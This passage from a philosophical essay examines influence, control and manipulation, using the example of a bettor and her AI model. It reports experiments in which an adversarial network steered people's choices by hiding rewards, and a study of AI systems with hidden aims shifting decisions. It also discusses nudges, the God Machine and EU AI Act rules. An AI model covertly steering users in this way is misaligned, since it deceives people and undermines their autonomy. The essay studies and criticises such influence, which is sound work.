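- a model of the person that predicts how she will respond;
- feedback about what she has done so far;
- a range of outcomes it can bring her to, depending on the target.

A good model can partly make up for poor feedback, and good feedback can partly make up for a poor model. Diana, the goddess who plans Ernie's theft before he exists, needs no feedback because her model of him is perfect. A thermostat has almost no model of a room but keeps checking the temperature. The cafeteria manager Carolyn can predict what a crowd will eat, which gives her control, in Ivanković and Moles's sense, over a layout's effects. But she can't get a particular customer to choose a particular dish.

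Most of the prior influences on Mara's betting lack some of these things. A television advert has a target, but it is the same for every viewer and can't change if she ignores it. Her father knew her well, but he could hardly adjust his influence once she left home. The betting app comes closest to having them all, since it can record her bets and change its offers. So even if a choice was already influenced, it may not have been controlled.

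Dennett also argues that people need to keep their thinking private to protect themselves from control. He agrees with the writer Sam Harris that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings", but adds that loving one's strings includes guarding them against would-be puppeteers. In the terms used here, privacy makes it harder for others to build a good model of a person or get feedback.

### A test with numbers

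Suppose Mara would choose each of two options, A and B, half the time if left alone. A leaflet that raises her chance of choosing A from 50 to 55 percent influences her. Someone who can pick either option and get her to choose it 95 percent of the time comes close to controlling her.

One way to express the difference is to subtract:

steering power = (chance of A when the other party aims at A) − (chance of A when the other party aims at B)

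The result is 0 if the other party's aim makes no difference, and 1 if it settles the matter. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Chance of A when the aim is A | Chance of A when the aim is B | Steering power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet for either option | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A door that someone can lock, where A is staying in | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Someone who can get either option at will | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

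The person with the key can take away Mara's option to leave without controlling her in Dennett's sense, because they can keep her in but can't make her go out. Control is therefore only one way an intervention can reduce autonomy.

The test also shows why control threatens autonomy more than influence does. Suppose Mara decides beforehand, and is equally likely to decide on A or B. Someone then gets her to choose A 95 percent of the time. Even if she always chooses A after deciding on A, she must also choose A 90 percent of the time after deciding on B, so her decision changes her chance of choosing A by at most 10 percentage points. With the leaflet, the same calculation gives 100 percent and 10 percent, so her decision can change that chance by up to 90 points. If the other party can steer her equally well in both directions, the most her decision can change that chance is 1 minus the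 steering power.

A high steering power doesn't prove a loss of autonomy, as with the friend who argued with Mara all evening. If a patient choosing between two drugs follows her doctor's recommendation 95 percent of the time, his steering power is 0.90. But if she would stop following his advice on learning that he was taking commissions, she is using his judgement to reach her own goals.

The score measures the power of whoever can choose the target. In version (c), Mara's assistant secretly tests messages on her, and its only target is to get her to stop betting. Suppose she bets on two evenings in ten under that target, and would bet on nine in ten if the company reversed it. The company has a steering power of 0.7 because it can choose either target, even though the assistant only ever tries to stop her betting.

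### Steering people in the laboratory

Since 2019, researchers have been testing how far a designer can steer people in a simple game. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a competition to test this in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They call the use of quantitative models to shape choices "choice engineering", and distinguish it from choice architecture, which relies on qualitative principles of psychology.

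In their game, a participant chooses between two options 100 times and sometimes wins a small sum. The designer decides, in advance or as the game goes on, which trials carry a reward on each option, and tries to get the participant to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. The rules require exactly 25 rewards on each option, so the designer can't put them all on the target. That still leaves about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements of the rewards.

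Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tried several arrangements on a simulated player. It followed Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner estimates each option's value from past rewards and more often picks the one with the higher estimate.

| How the designer placed the rewards | Choices of the target |
|---|---|
| Target rewards first, the others last | 55% |
| Fixed order, based on the correct model of the player | 64% |
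| Adjusted after each choice, based on the correct model | 70% |
| Fixed order, based on a wrong model | 53% |
| Adjusted after each choice, based on a wrong model | 52% |

Feedback raised the figure by six points when the designer had the right model, but barely helped when the model was wrong. So a company that records everything a person does can't necessarily steer her.

A year later, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered real people in the same game. They first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played the game under ordinary conditions. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this network, because training it directly on people would have taken too many games. They rewarded the adversary whenever the network chose the target. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 people recruited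 online.

Those people chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the imitation. Simulated games suggest that the adversary mostly worked by hiding rewards. Once a player settled on the target, the adversary placed rewards on the other option, where the player was unlikely to find them. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly assigned more rewards to the target. One simulated player tended to go back to the target after trying the other option without getting a reward, so the adversary put a reward on the other option just after the player left it.

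If the method works equally well for either option, 70 percent gives a steering power of 0.40, which is four times the leaflet's but well short of control.

Dezfouli and colleagues tested the approach on two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the person was doing. Over 350 trials, 139 people made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. So a model without feedback had a real but small effect, in a task that gave it very few ways to influence people.

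The other task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could pass some to a trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the person passed on, and the trustee decided how much to give back. The adversary played the trustee in two versions, the first trained to maximise its own earnings and the second to make the two players' earnings equal. The first version repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. It earned more than the second version or a trustee that repaid at random, while the second version left the smallest gap between the players' earnings. This is the study's clearest evidence of a range of outcomes, because the same method produced different results when the researchers changed the training goal.

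In a press release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency behind the study, Amir Dezfouli called the work "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering".

Dan and Loewenstein's competition then tested many designs on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describes the winning entry. The algorithm got people to choose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly what the neural network had achieved in 2020. The winners based it on a qualitative hunch that people are drawn to regular patterns. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before rewarding it more often again. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she returned to the target. Even a quite crude model of a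 person can therefore be good enough to steer her choices.

The participants earned one cent per reward and were trying to win as much as they could, but the steering cost them money. Under the winning algorithm, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. The rest seldom tried the other option and often found nothing when they did, so they had reason to think it was worse. A person can therefore respond sensibly to her evidence and still be steered by whoever arranges it.

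People also differ widely in how susceptible they are, which the averages don't show. George, Iyer and colleagues report in *Attractor Inversion* that a person's earlier play predicted their susceptibility to an adversary of this kind (correlation −0.60), and they class 36 percent of people as resistant. If, for example, 36 percent of players stayed at 50 percent, the rest would need to average about 81 percent to produce an overall figure of 70 percent, and the adversary's steering power over them would be 0.62 rather than 0.40. George and colleagues also propose that auditors fit such models to a platform's records and look for unnatural shifts in how users respond to rewards. That would be valuable if it worked, but their evidence comes from two laboratory tasks.

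These experiments may overstate what companies can do, because the participants had no reason to care which option they chose, whereas Mara may care a great deal about betting or about saving for a holiday. They may also understate it, because the rules forced the designers to spend half their rewards on the option they wanted people to avoid, which no betting app has to do. Steering also doesn't require a game with rewards. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI systems with hidden aims shifted financial and emotional decisions in a trial with 233 people.

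### How much nudges change

Nudges usually have much weaker effects. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, found an average effect of 0.43, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results). But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so this figure may be too high. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14. If half of people would choose an option without a nudge, an effect of 0.04 would raise that share to roughly 52 percent.

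Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem by collecting all the trials run by two large American nudge units, teams that design nudges for public bodies. Across 126 trials covering about 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. They attributed about 70 percent of this gap to publication bias, made worse by small studies, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

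Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a d of 1.16 for their algorithm, 29 times that of an average nudge. This ratio exaggerates the difference in strength because they averaged 100 choices by each person, which smooths out much of the chance variation in a single choice. In percentage points, which give a fairer but still rough comparison, the effect was about 20 for the algorithm in the laboratory and 1.4 for the average nudge in the field.

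An average nudge is therefore far from control. A government that could move people 1.4 points in either direction from 50 percent would have a steering power of about 0.03. But the average can mislead, because a few nudges have very large effects, such as a pension default that hardly anyone leaves.

A government can also produce a predictable overall effect without controlling anyone. If ten million people receive a letter that works as well as the average nudge, about 140,000 of them will act differently, though nobody may be able to say which ones. The government has considerable power over the overall result but very little over any one citizen. Defenders of nudging can fairly cite the small effect on each person when accused of supporting control. But someone who was moved by the letter without being given a reason may still have lost a little autonomy.

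### The God Machine

The nudge units reach almost everyone but change little. In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine*, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) imagine a computer that almost never acts but always succeeds when it does. It monitors everyone's thoughts and steps in only when a person is about to do something atrocious. If a man is about to decide to commit murder, the machine changes his mind without his noticing.

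They introduced the God Machine in a debate about moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people behave better. The best-known critic, the bioethicist John Harris, objects that people must keep the "freedom to fall", because someone who can't choose wrongly deserves no credit for choosing well. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* presents this as a prominent objection to changing emotions and motives directly rather than improving people's understanding of moral questions. Harris also argues that such changes undercut moral reasoning, as Persson and Savulescu (2016) report in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, and he directs his argument about freedom at the God Machine in particular.

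Harris accused Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves about freedom. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they reply that they had been talking about two different things. They concede that the God Machine undermines freedom, and say that for this reason it isn't moral enhancement as they understand it. But they deny that moral enhancement has to undermine freedom. A person with stronger sympathy still has to judge who is suffering and what would help, and she can still decide to do nothing.

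The test of control supports this distinction up to a point. A drug that made Mara more sympathetic might raise her chance of helping a stranger from 50 to 60 percent. It would influence her without controlling her, because whoever gave it to her couldn't choose which stranger she helped or correct her if she walked past. By contrast, the God Machine has a target, an excellent model and constant feedback, and when it acts, the man's own decision has no effect on the outcome.

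However, changing someone's dispositions can take away her autonomy even if nobody controls her afterwards. If the psychologists who replace Sally's values while she sleeps left the country the next morning, they would have no feedback and no power over what she did next, but she would still have lost the ability to govern herself by her old values. So Persson and Savulescu are right that changing someone's dispositions need not undermine her freedom, but the absence of control isn't enough to show that a particular change is harmless.

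The machine's range is harder to assess. It can stop a murder but can't make anyone eat soup instead of salad, so it resembles the door that someone can lock but can't push her through. A woman who never considers an atrocity makes every choice as she would have without the machine. Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that she might still be unfree. He draws on Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination and examines the power the technology would give some people over others, even if it blocked only immoral choices.

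Whether Sparrow is right about her depends largely on who can change the list of forbidden acts. If nobody can, the machine removes only a few terrible options. If its operators can add to the list freely, they could forbid even ordinary choices, such as eating salad. This power would give them control in Dennett's sense over everyone, even if they rarely used it. Accounts of autonomy differ on whether she loses anything before the operators use it, as they do about the kindly master, but it would be foolish to wait until then to object.

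A more realistic version of the machine is an assistant that blocks Mara's bets only when she is about to lose her rent money. It might step in twice a year. To judge how much power it has over her, we would need to know what else it could block, who decides what it blocks, and whether she could switch it off.

### Many influences and one coordinated source

The effect of many influences on a choice depends on whether they push in the same direction, so their number alone doesn't show that one more is unimportant. People who defend the no-loss claim often list the many things that had already influenced a choice, which makes one more influence seem unimportant.

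Suppose 25 separate influences act on Mara's chance of placing a bet, and each one raises or lowers it by 1 percentage point. If they are independent and equally likely to push either way, most of them cancel. Let each push be x, and let S be the sum of all N pushes. The average of S is zero, because the positive and negative pushes balance in the long run. To find how far S typically strays from zero, square it:

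S² = (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) + (all the products of two different pushes)

Suppose N independent influences each push a choice by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let S be their sum. Expanding S² gives the square of each influence plus products of different influences. Each square is 1, and the products average zero because they are as likely to be −1 as +1. The average of S² is therefore N, and the typical size of S is √N. If the influences all push the same way, the size of S is N.

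| Number of 1-point pushes | Typical net push if independent | Net push if coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 4 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 9 | 3 points | 9 points |
| 25 | 5 points | 25 points |

If Mara starts at 50 percent, 25 independent influences would typically leave her near 45 or 55 percent. A single company directing all 25 could move her to 75 or 25 percent. (Real influences don't add up this neatly, especially near 0 or 100 percent.) The company would have a steering power of 0.50, while each independent influence would have at most 0.02. The independent influences may still move her five points, but the direction depends on chance rather than on anyone's wishes.

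This supports the safeguard that Skinner himself saw in spreading control over many agencies. It also exposes a weakness in the argument from a long list of existing influences. Mara's father, friends, newspapers and genes may have influenced her betting for years but left most of the decision to her because they pulled in different directions. One more influence of the same size would hardly matter, but an assistant that sends her reminders, sorts her news and answers her questions could let one company align many influences at once, even if their number stayed the same.

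Influences can also line up without anybody coordinating them. Competing bookmakers partly cancel out each other's influence on which site Mara uses, but they all want her to bet. If 20 of the 25 influences push her towards betting and 5 push her away, the net push is 15 points towards betting. This strong influence may do her more harm than a deliberate plan would, but it isn't control, because none of the bookmakers could reverse the whole push.

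The same arithmetic applies to one source over time. Suppose something shifts Mara's chance of betting by 0.1 percentage points each day. If the direction varies at random, the typical net shift after a year is about 1.9 points, since the square root of 365 is about 19. If every shift goes the same way, the net shift is 36.5 points. A feedback loop can keep the shifts in the same direction even when each one is too small for her to notice.

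Dividing the same powers among several companies would help Mara only if those companies influenced her independently. Five assistants from five companies might all run on the same model or earn money from the same advertisers. Their influences would then tend to add up, much as if she had only one assistant.

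## Telling manipulation from other influence

An influence can be manipulative without being strong. A guilt trip is manipulative even if it seldom works, while a good argument usually isn't, even if it persuades many people. So we can't tell whether an assistant manipulates Mara by measuring how much it changes her betting.

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Most manipulation is ordinary, unlike what Pereboom's neuroscientists do to Professor Plum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya after his reasons fail to persuade her, including charming her, exaggerating the benefits, nagging, making her doubt her own judgement, and sulking until she gives in. It is much harder to say what these tactics have in common.

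### Going round a person's reasoning

One common view is that manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's capacity to reason. If a subliminal message in a film made viewers buy Coke, their reasoning would play no part in the purchase, and the message would seem clearly manipulative. (Such messages probably don't work nearly this well.)

But few manipulators bypass their target's reasoning so completely. When Irving sulks, Tonya thinks it over and gives in because she wants to keep him as a friend. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would include too much. A job applicant's smart interview outfit is little evidence of what she is like from day to day, yet hardly anyone would call her manipulative for wearing it.

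The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that a manipulator can even work entirely through good reasons. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who wants an elderly patient to turn down an expensive treatment. He could tell her that 90 percent of patients survive it. He tells her instead that 10 percent do not, and she decides that it is too risky. The doctor said nothing false and caused no panic, but he exploited a flaw in how people handle risk. Gorin then removes the flaw:

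- Somebody plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie.
- Candidate Green cares only about global warming, and most of her voters oppose what she wants to do about it. She finds out which other policies are most popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. We may suppose that these policies really are the right ones.

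In both cases, people have good reasons for what they do and act on those reasons. Gorin's explanation is that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they will use a good reason whenever it works best.

A defender of the bypassing view can fairly reply that Green hid her real priority, which voters needed to know to reason well about her. The would-be liar is a harder case for this view. Everything he told you was true, and he never told the lie that would have harmed you. But if you found his diary a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you.

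### Trickery and pressure

In an influential 1996 account, Robert Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting he himself considers ideal. Iago does this when he sets out to make Othello jealous, knowing that Othello has no cause to be.

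Judging influence by the manipulator's own standards makes manipulation similar to lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. But it gives the wrong result for people with sufficiently strange standards. In Werner (2024), *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, a man called Egon is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By his own standards he never leads anybody astray, so on this account he can never manipulate anyone, even though he plays on people's emotions whenever it suits him. Jason Hanna avoids this result by using objective standards, but somebody then has to settle which emotions are objectively appropriate.

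Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out much that people call manipulation. In one of Michael Klenk's examples, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. He is pressuring her, not trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. They describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. This account fits Mark and a nagging teenager, but not Iago, who leads Othello to ruin while posing as his friend. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as only one kind of manipulation. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases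 but doesn't explain why the two belong together.

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. If so, trickery and pressure are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. This fits a father who buys his son a new phone to stop the nagging, though he knows he shouldn't. It fits Carola less well, because if she thinks keeping Mark safe is worth a bad lunch, she is following her better judgement when she eats it.

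### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in her decision-making. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

This definition covers a betting company that works out which evenings a customer is lonely and sends its offers then. She sees the offer but doesn't know why it came that evening. The definition also covers the doctor who chose to mention the 10 percent, because his patient didn't know that the wording was influencing the decision.

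The view that manipulation must be hidden doesn't cover the teenager who nags their father for a phone, because the father knows exactly what is going on. Werner says that Susser and colleagues would classify open influence as either persuasion or coercion. But nagging offers no new reason, and it isn't much of a threat. Radim Belohrad proposes that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager makes no secret of wanting a phone.

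So not all manipulation is hidden. The definition still identifies the hidden kind, which matters for autonomy because a person can't decide whether to resist an influence she doesn't know about.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to do. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that a manipulator doesn't choose his method because it will help the other person see her reasons. The test is roughly whether he would have chosen a different method if this one had not shown her any reasons. A persuader would have, but a manipulator would have kept the same method as long as it still worked.

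A picture or a display of emotion can show someone her reasons, just as an argument can. For example, a photograph of a diseased lung can make a smoker grasp a danger she had only heard about.

Mark, the teenager and Candidate Green all fail the test, and so does a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level because people then take more of it. The test also allows for manipulators who don't realise what they are doing, such as someone who sulks because all he can think about is getting his way.

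The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps those that raise sales. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, the algorithm doesn't manipulate anybody, though a person who chose the same notifications might. If a lack of concern for reasons is enough, the algorithm can manipulate people.

The account is too broad. The job applicant presumably chose her outfit because it would make a good impression, so she counts as manipulating too. Klenk accepts that lovers and the parents of small children often manipulate, and holds that whether this is wrong depends on the context. The second condition for avoiding manipulation, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, is a bigger problem. A teacher might pick an explanation purely to help a pupil see why an answer is right, but only confuse him. Read strictly,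 the account implies that she manipulated him, when she only explained badly.

No definition of manipulation has won general acceptance. Shlomo Cohen argues that none will, because cases of manipulation resemble one another in several ways but no single feature is common to all of them. Anne Barnhill suggests finding the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. People who disagree about whether to call a message manipulative can still agree that it was false, hid its purpose or exploited a weakness.

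### Whether manipulation always costs autonomy

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation harms autonomy because it can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen or to act for reasons that aren't their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that at most manipulation happens to reduce autonomy, as most bottles happen to be plastic. They don't think it does so by definition, as a bachelor is unmarried by definition.

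Their example is an app called Breakthrough. Its maker, Johannes, values autonomy above everything else and wants to free people from habit and social expectation. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where other people's expectations may have shaped their choices, and gives them chances to reconsider. It draws on the user's own motives and on what its algorithm judges to be good reasons. Cordula, a keen user, stops seeing several old friends because those friendships now seem merely conventional to her. She trains for a triathlon instead and is content with the change.

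Klenk and Hancock argue that Cordula is autonomous on two leading accounts, since she can assess her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and she responds to reasons. Yet the app seems to have an overpowering influence on her life, and they conclude that she is both autonomous and manipulated.

The case is less clear on Christman's early historical account, which asks whether Cordula would have resisted the app's influence if she had paid attention to it. The answer depends on details that the story leaves open:

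- Suppose the app tells her why it is asking about each friendship, and she would be happy with the process if she looked at it closely. She passes Christman's test, but it is then hard to say how the app manipulated her. The uneasy feeling that remains may be about how much she depends on it.
- Suppose instead that the app has learned that she doubts her friends most when one of them has just cancelled on her, and it always asks about them then. If she would be dismayed to find this out, the app probably did manipulate her. But she also fails Christman's test, so she has lost some autonomy.

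Neither version is a case of manipulation without a loss. A counterexample needs a manipulative process that the person would still accept once she understood it. Gorin mentions a better candidate, a doctor who uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that her considered judgement supports. Once she has recovered, she may well not want to disown how she reached it. The man who planned to lie to you is another candidate. You would resent him but have no reason to give up beliefs that he supported with sound arguments.

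Klenk and Hancock also offer a general argument. However sincerely Cordula endorses a choice, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to have her reasons for endorsing it, and so on. Manipulation could have occurred at any step, and a theory that required every step to be free of it would make autonomy impossible. This is right, but it doesn't show that manipulation at a given step is harmless. A historical theorist doesn't have to check every earlier influence before asking whether she would disown this one.

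The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves its target to make her own choice, and so doesn't undermine her autonomy. Othello still makes his own choice when Iago tricks him into believing that his wife is unfaithful. But because his belief is false, he can't do what he set out to do, and it seems natural to count this as a loss of at least one kind of autonomy.

A manipulative influence may also cost some autonomy and protect more. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. One can say that he undermined her autonomy for an evening and protected it overall. This would explain why he did nothing wrong on balance, and also why it would have been better to find an honest way of helping her. (Enoch's account gives a similar verdict on helpful nudges.)

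Whether manipulation reduces autonomy therefore depends partly on how manipulation is defined. If it is hidden influence that exploits a weakness, some loss of autonomy is very likely. If it is influence that is careless about reasons, the loss is common but not certain, as Klenk says, because a careless influence may happen to show the person what she needed to see. Someone who accuses an AI system of manipulation still has to show what its user lost. But this doesn't show that the user lost nothing, as the no-loss claim requires.

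### Whether nudges manipulate

According to Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, the philosopher Neil Levy thinks that nudges address people's reasoning mechanisms and so don't have to work against reason. He thinks they do this by making considerations stand out and disposing people to give them the weight they deserve. On this view, a good nudge gives a person a reason, as when putting fruit where she will see it reminds her that she likes fruit.

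The difficulty is that bad reasons can stand out too. A tobacco advert may highlight that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy would say that the mechanism is misfiring in such cases. Parmer sympathises with this reply but thinks we can't assess it until we know how the mechanisms work.

His own proposal is that nudges work through heuristics, which are simple rules for deciding on the basis of only some of the available information. A shopper may take the first option that is good enough. An employee who doesn't know enough to choose a pension may leave the default as it is. Parmer argues that people who decide in this way can still be reasoning well, on two conditions:

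1. The rule is a good one for the situation. Leaving the default alone is sensible if an expert picked it as a recommendation.
2. The person can drop the rule when she sees a reason to. If she learns that the pension company picked the default for its own benefit, she can look at the alternatives.

Some nudges would fail. Candidates listed first on a ballot often gain a few votes from their position. If some voters simply pick the first name, they are using a rule they would themselves call arbitrary. It is also uncertain how often people meet the second condition. As far as Parmer knows, nobody has directly tested whether seeing a reason to choose differently stops a nudge from working.

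But people can be manipulated even when they reason well. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. They judge it by their own standards and could easily walk on, but the layout leads them to buy a worse snack, as the grocer intended. Parmer thinks this is manipulative because the grocer relies on his customers to guide themselves. He concludes that they lose autonomy in some way other than failing to guide themselves, but he doesn't settle which.

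A simpler explanation of the loss may be that the customer reasons soundly, but the grocer has kept from her a fact she needs. Taking the first adequate snack is a good rule if the shelves are in no particular order, or if somebody arranged them for customers' benefit. Neither is true in this shop. If she knew what the grocer was doing, she would have a reason to keep looking, and the layout works partly because she doesn't know.

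### The same prompt from two senders

Suppose a phone shows its owner the message "You have been sitting for three hours. A short walk would do your back good." The message is true, and she goes for a walk. In one case the app sends it because she asked for help with her back. In another, her health insurer sends it through the app to reduce the cost of claims.

On the trickery account, neither message is manipulative, since neither gives her a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. Neither message pressures her, either. The insurer's motive alone doesn't make the message manipulative. Klenk points out that a company can put up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine without caring about the ends of everyone who walks past. In both cases she has the same reason to walk that afternoon, and it would be strange to say that the insurer's motive made her walk any less her own.

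A sender's purpose affects what it would do if circumstances changed. The insurer might switch to frightening her if that worked better than informing her, and the app might not mention physiotherapy if it were better for her back than walking but cost the insurer more. A sender who acts for her sake would have to stop when the messages stopped helping her. The insurer has no such reason to stop, and she can't tell which kind of sender she has while the messages happen to suit them both.

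Good advice can be part of a manipulative plan. If the insurer sends her fifty helpful prompts so that she will trust the fifty-first, and uses that one to talk her out of a justified claim, it is doing what Gorin's liar did.

So she has an interest in knowing who sends the prompts and why, even if every prompt so far has been true. Even an app that acts entirely for her sake would be manipulative on Klenk's account if it chose whichever wording got her out of her chair, whether or not that wording informed her.

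### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal test of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it the same month. The guidelines don't bind the courts. The article bans placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if the system meets three conditions:

- **Technique.** It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The guidelines' examples include images that flash past too quickly for a viewer to register, background sound that makes people anxious, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice.
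- **Effect on the decision.** Its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial.

The test comes closest to the account of Susser and colleagues, because the Act's preamble describes techniques that people aren't consciously aware of. But the preamble also mentions people who notice a technique and still can't resist it, which brings in something like pressure. The law resembles Klenk's account in that an effect is enough, so a company can't defend itself by saying that it never meant to distort anybody's choices. The guidelines extend the ban to systems that picked up manipulative techniques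 in training without anyone intending it.

The harm condition, which most of the philosophical accounts lack, makes the ban much narrower than a ban on manipulation. A system that secretly steered people into eating better would probably be legal under Article 5(1)(a), because significant harm would be hard to show, but its users might still have lost autonomy. Compliance with the article is therefore poor evidence that a system leaves autonomy intact.

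The condition about the decision is also useful, because it accounts for the other influences on a person. It compares what she decided with what she would have decided without the system but with the same upbringing, friends and other adverts. A company therefore can't defend itself under this test by pointing out that she was already influenced by them.

### If manipulation is everywhere

The fact that people manipulate one another all the time doesn't show that one more manipulative influence changes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about nudges with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so full that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He notices a rival for the same job standing by the door and bumps him out onto the platform just as the door closes. Jones is still to blame, even though somebody was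 bound to bump the rival on that journey.

The story deals with the version of the objection in which "manipulate" only means "influence". If the earlier influences really were manipulative, the objection is no better. On the trickery account, a person who already holds three false beliefs is worse off with a fourth. If several people are already pressuring her, she may give in to one more whose pressure she could have resisted on its own. If others have hidden their influence from her, another hidden influence leaves her understanding her situation even less well. Whether a sender cared about showing her reasons doesn't depend on whether anyone else did.

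A stronger version of the objection is that most everyday manipulation is harmless. Cohen argues that people constantly use non-rational influence to put each other at ease, and Buss gives the example of courtship, which may even require some manipulation. They may well be right, but this shows only that a particular intervention might be harmless. Its defender still has to explain why it is more like courtship than like the grocer's shelves.

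The claim that somebody is already being manipulated also needs evidence. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected that they inferred this largely from purchases that seemed irrational to them, and that they showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Even if her criticism is unfair, a company could make the same mistake about Mara. It may be convinced that the adverts make her bet, and that secretly steering her would only undo their effect, when she simply likes football and can afford to lose the money.

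## What asking people can and cannot settle

A company that wondered whether its secret messages had reduced Mara's autonomy could ask her, or it could ask a few hundred strangers about a case like hers. Psychologists have done both. Some influence people and then ask them how free they felt. Others have people read a story and judge a person whose act had an outside cause.

### When somebody planned it

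Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 people in the United States about factory workers who raid a village for food during a shortage and kill innocent people. In one version, the government had caused the shortage on purpose so that the workers would attack. In the other, it had accidentally destroyed farm machinery and food stores. The workers knew nothing of any plot, but participants still blamed them less after the plot (an average rating of 4.35) than after the accident (5.32).

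A second study, with 334 people, used the same plot except that the workers attacked either the village the government intended or one on the other side of the country. People blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 versus 4.27).

Phillips and Shaw think people see a successful plan as control from a distance. In their last study, 300 people each read one of four stories. They agreed much more strongly that the first party "made" the other act when the first party had intended the result (5.27 versus 3.51), but they didn't think the situation itself had exerted any more pressure.

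This evidence is a problem for anyone who argues that an agent's intentions reduce people's autonomy. The workers had the same hunger, the same news and the same options in both versions of the first story, so they had the same control over their choice whatever the government intended. The government also had no more power to redirect them when they happened to pick the village it intended. So people seem to infer control from a plan's success, which isn't a reliable sign of it.

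### When somebody goes round a person's reasoning

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested the features of manipulation one at a time. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using variations on six stories. In one story, something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee, a businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man called Cedric hits his head and dies. The versions range from one where a pigeon dropped a nut to one where a tourist who wants Cedric dead dropped a pill that makes the businessman want to kill.

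The first experiment compared the extremes. The businessman and his counterparts in the other stories scored 5.74 out of 7 for responsibility when the first cause was something like the pigeon, and 3.52 when it was something like the tourist with the pill. The score averages ratings of moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation. Each of the other six experiments added one feature to the first cause.

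| Feature added to the first cause | Second person's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
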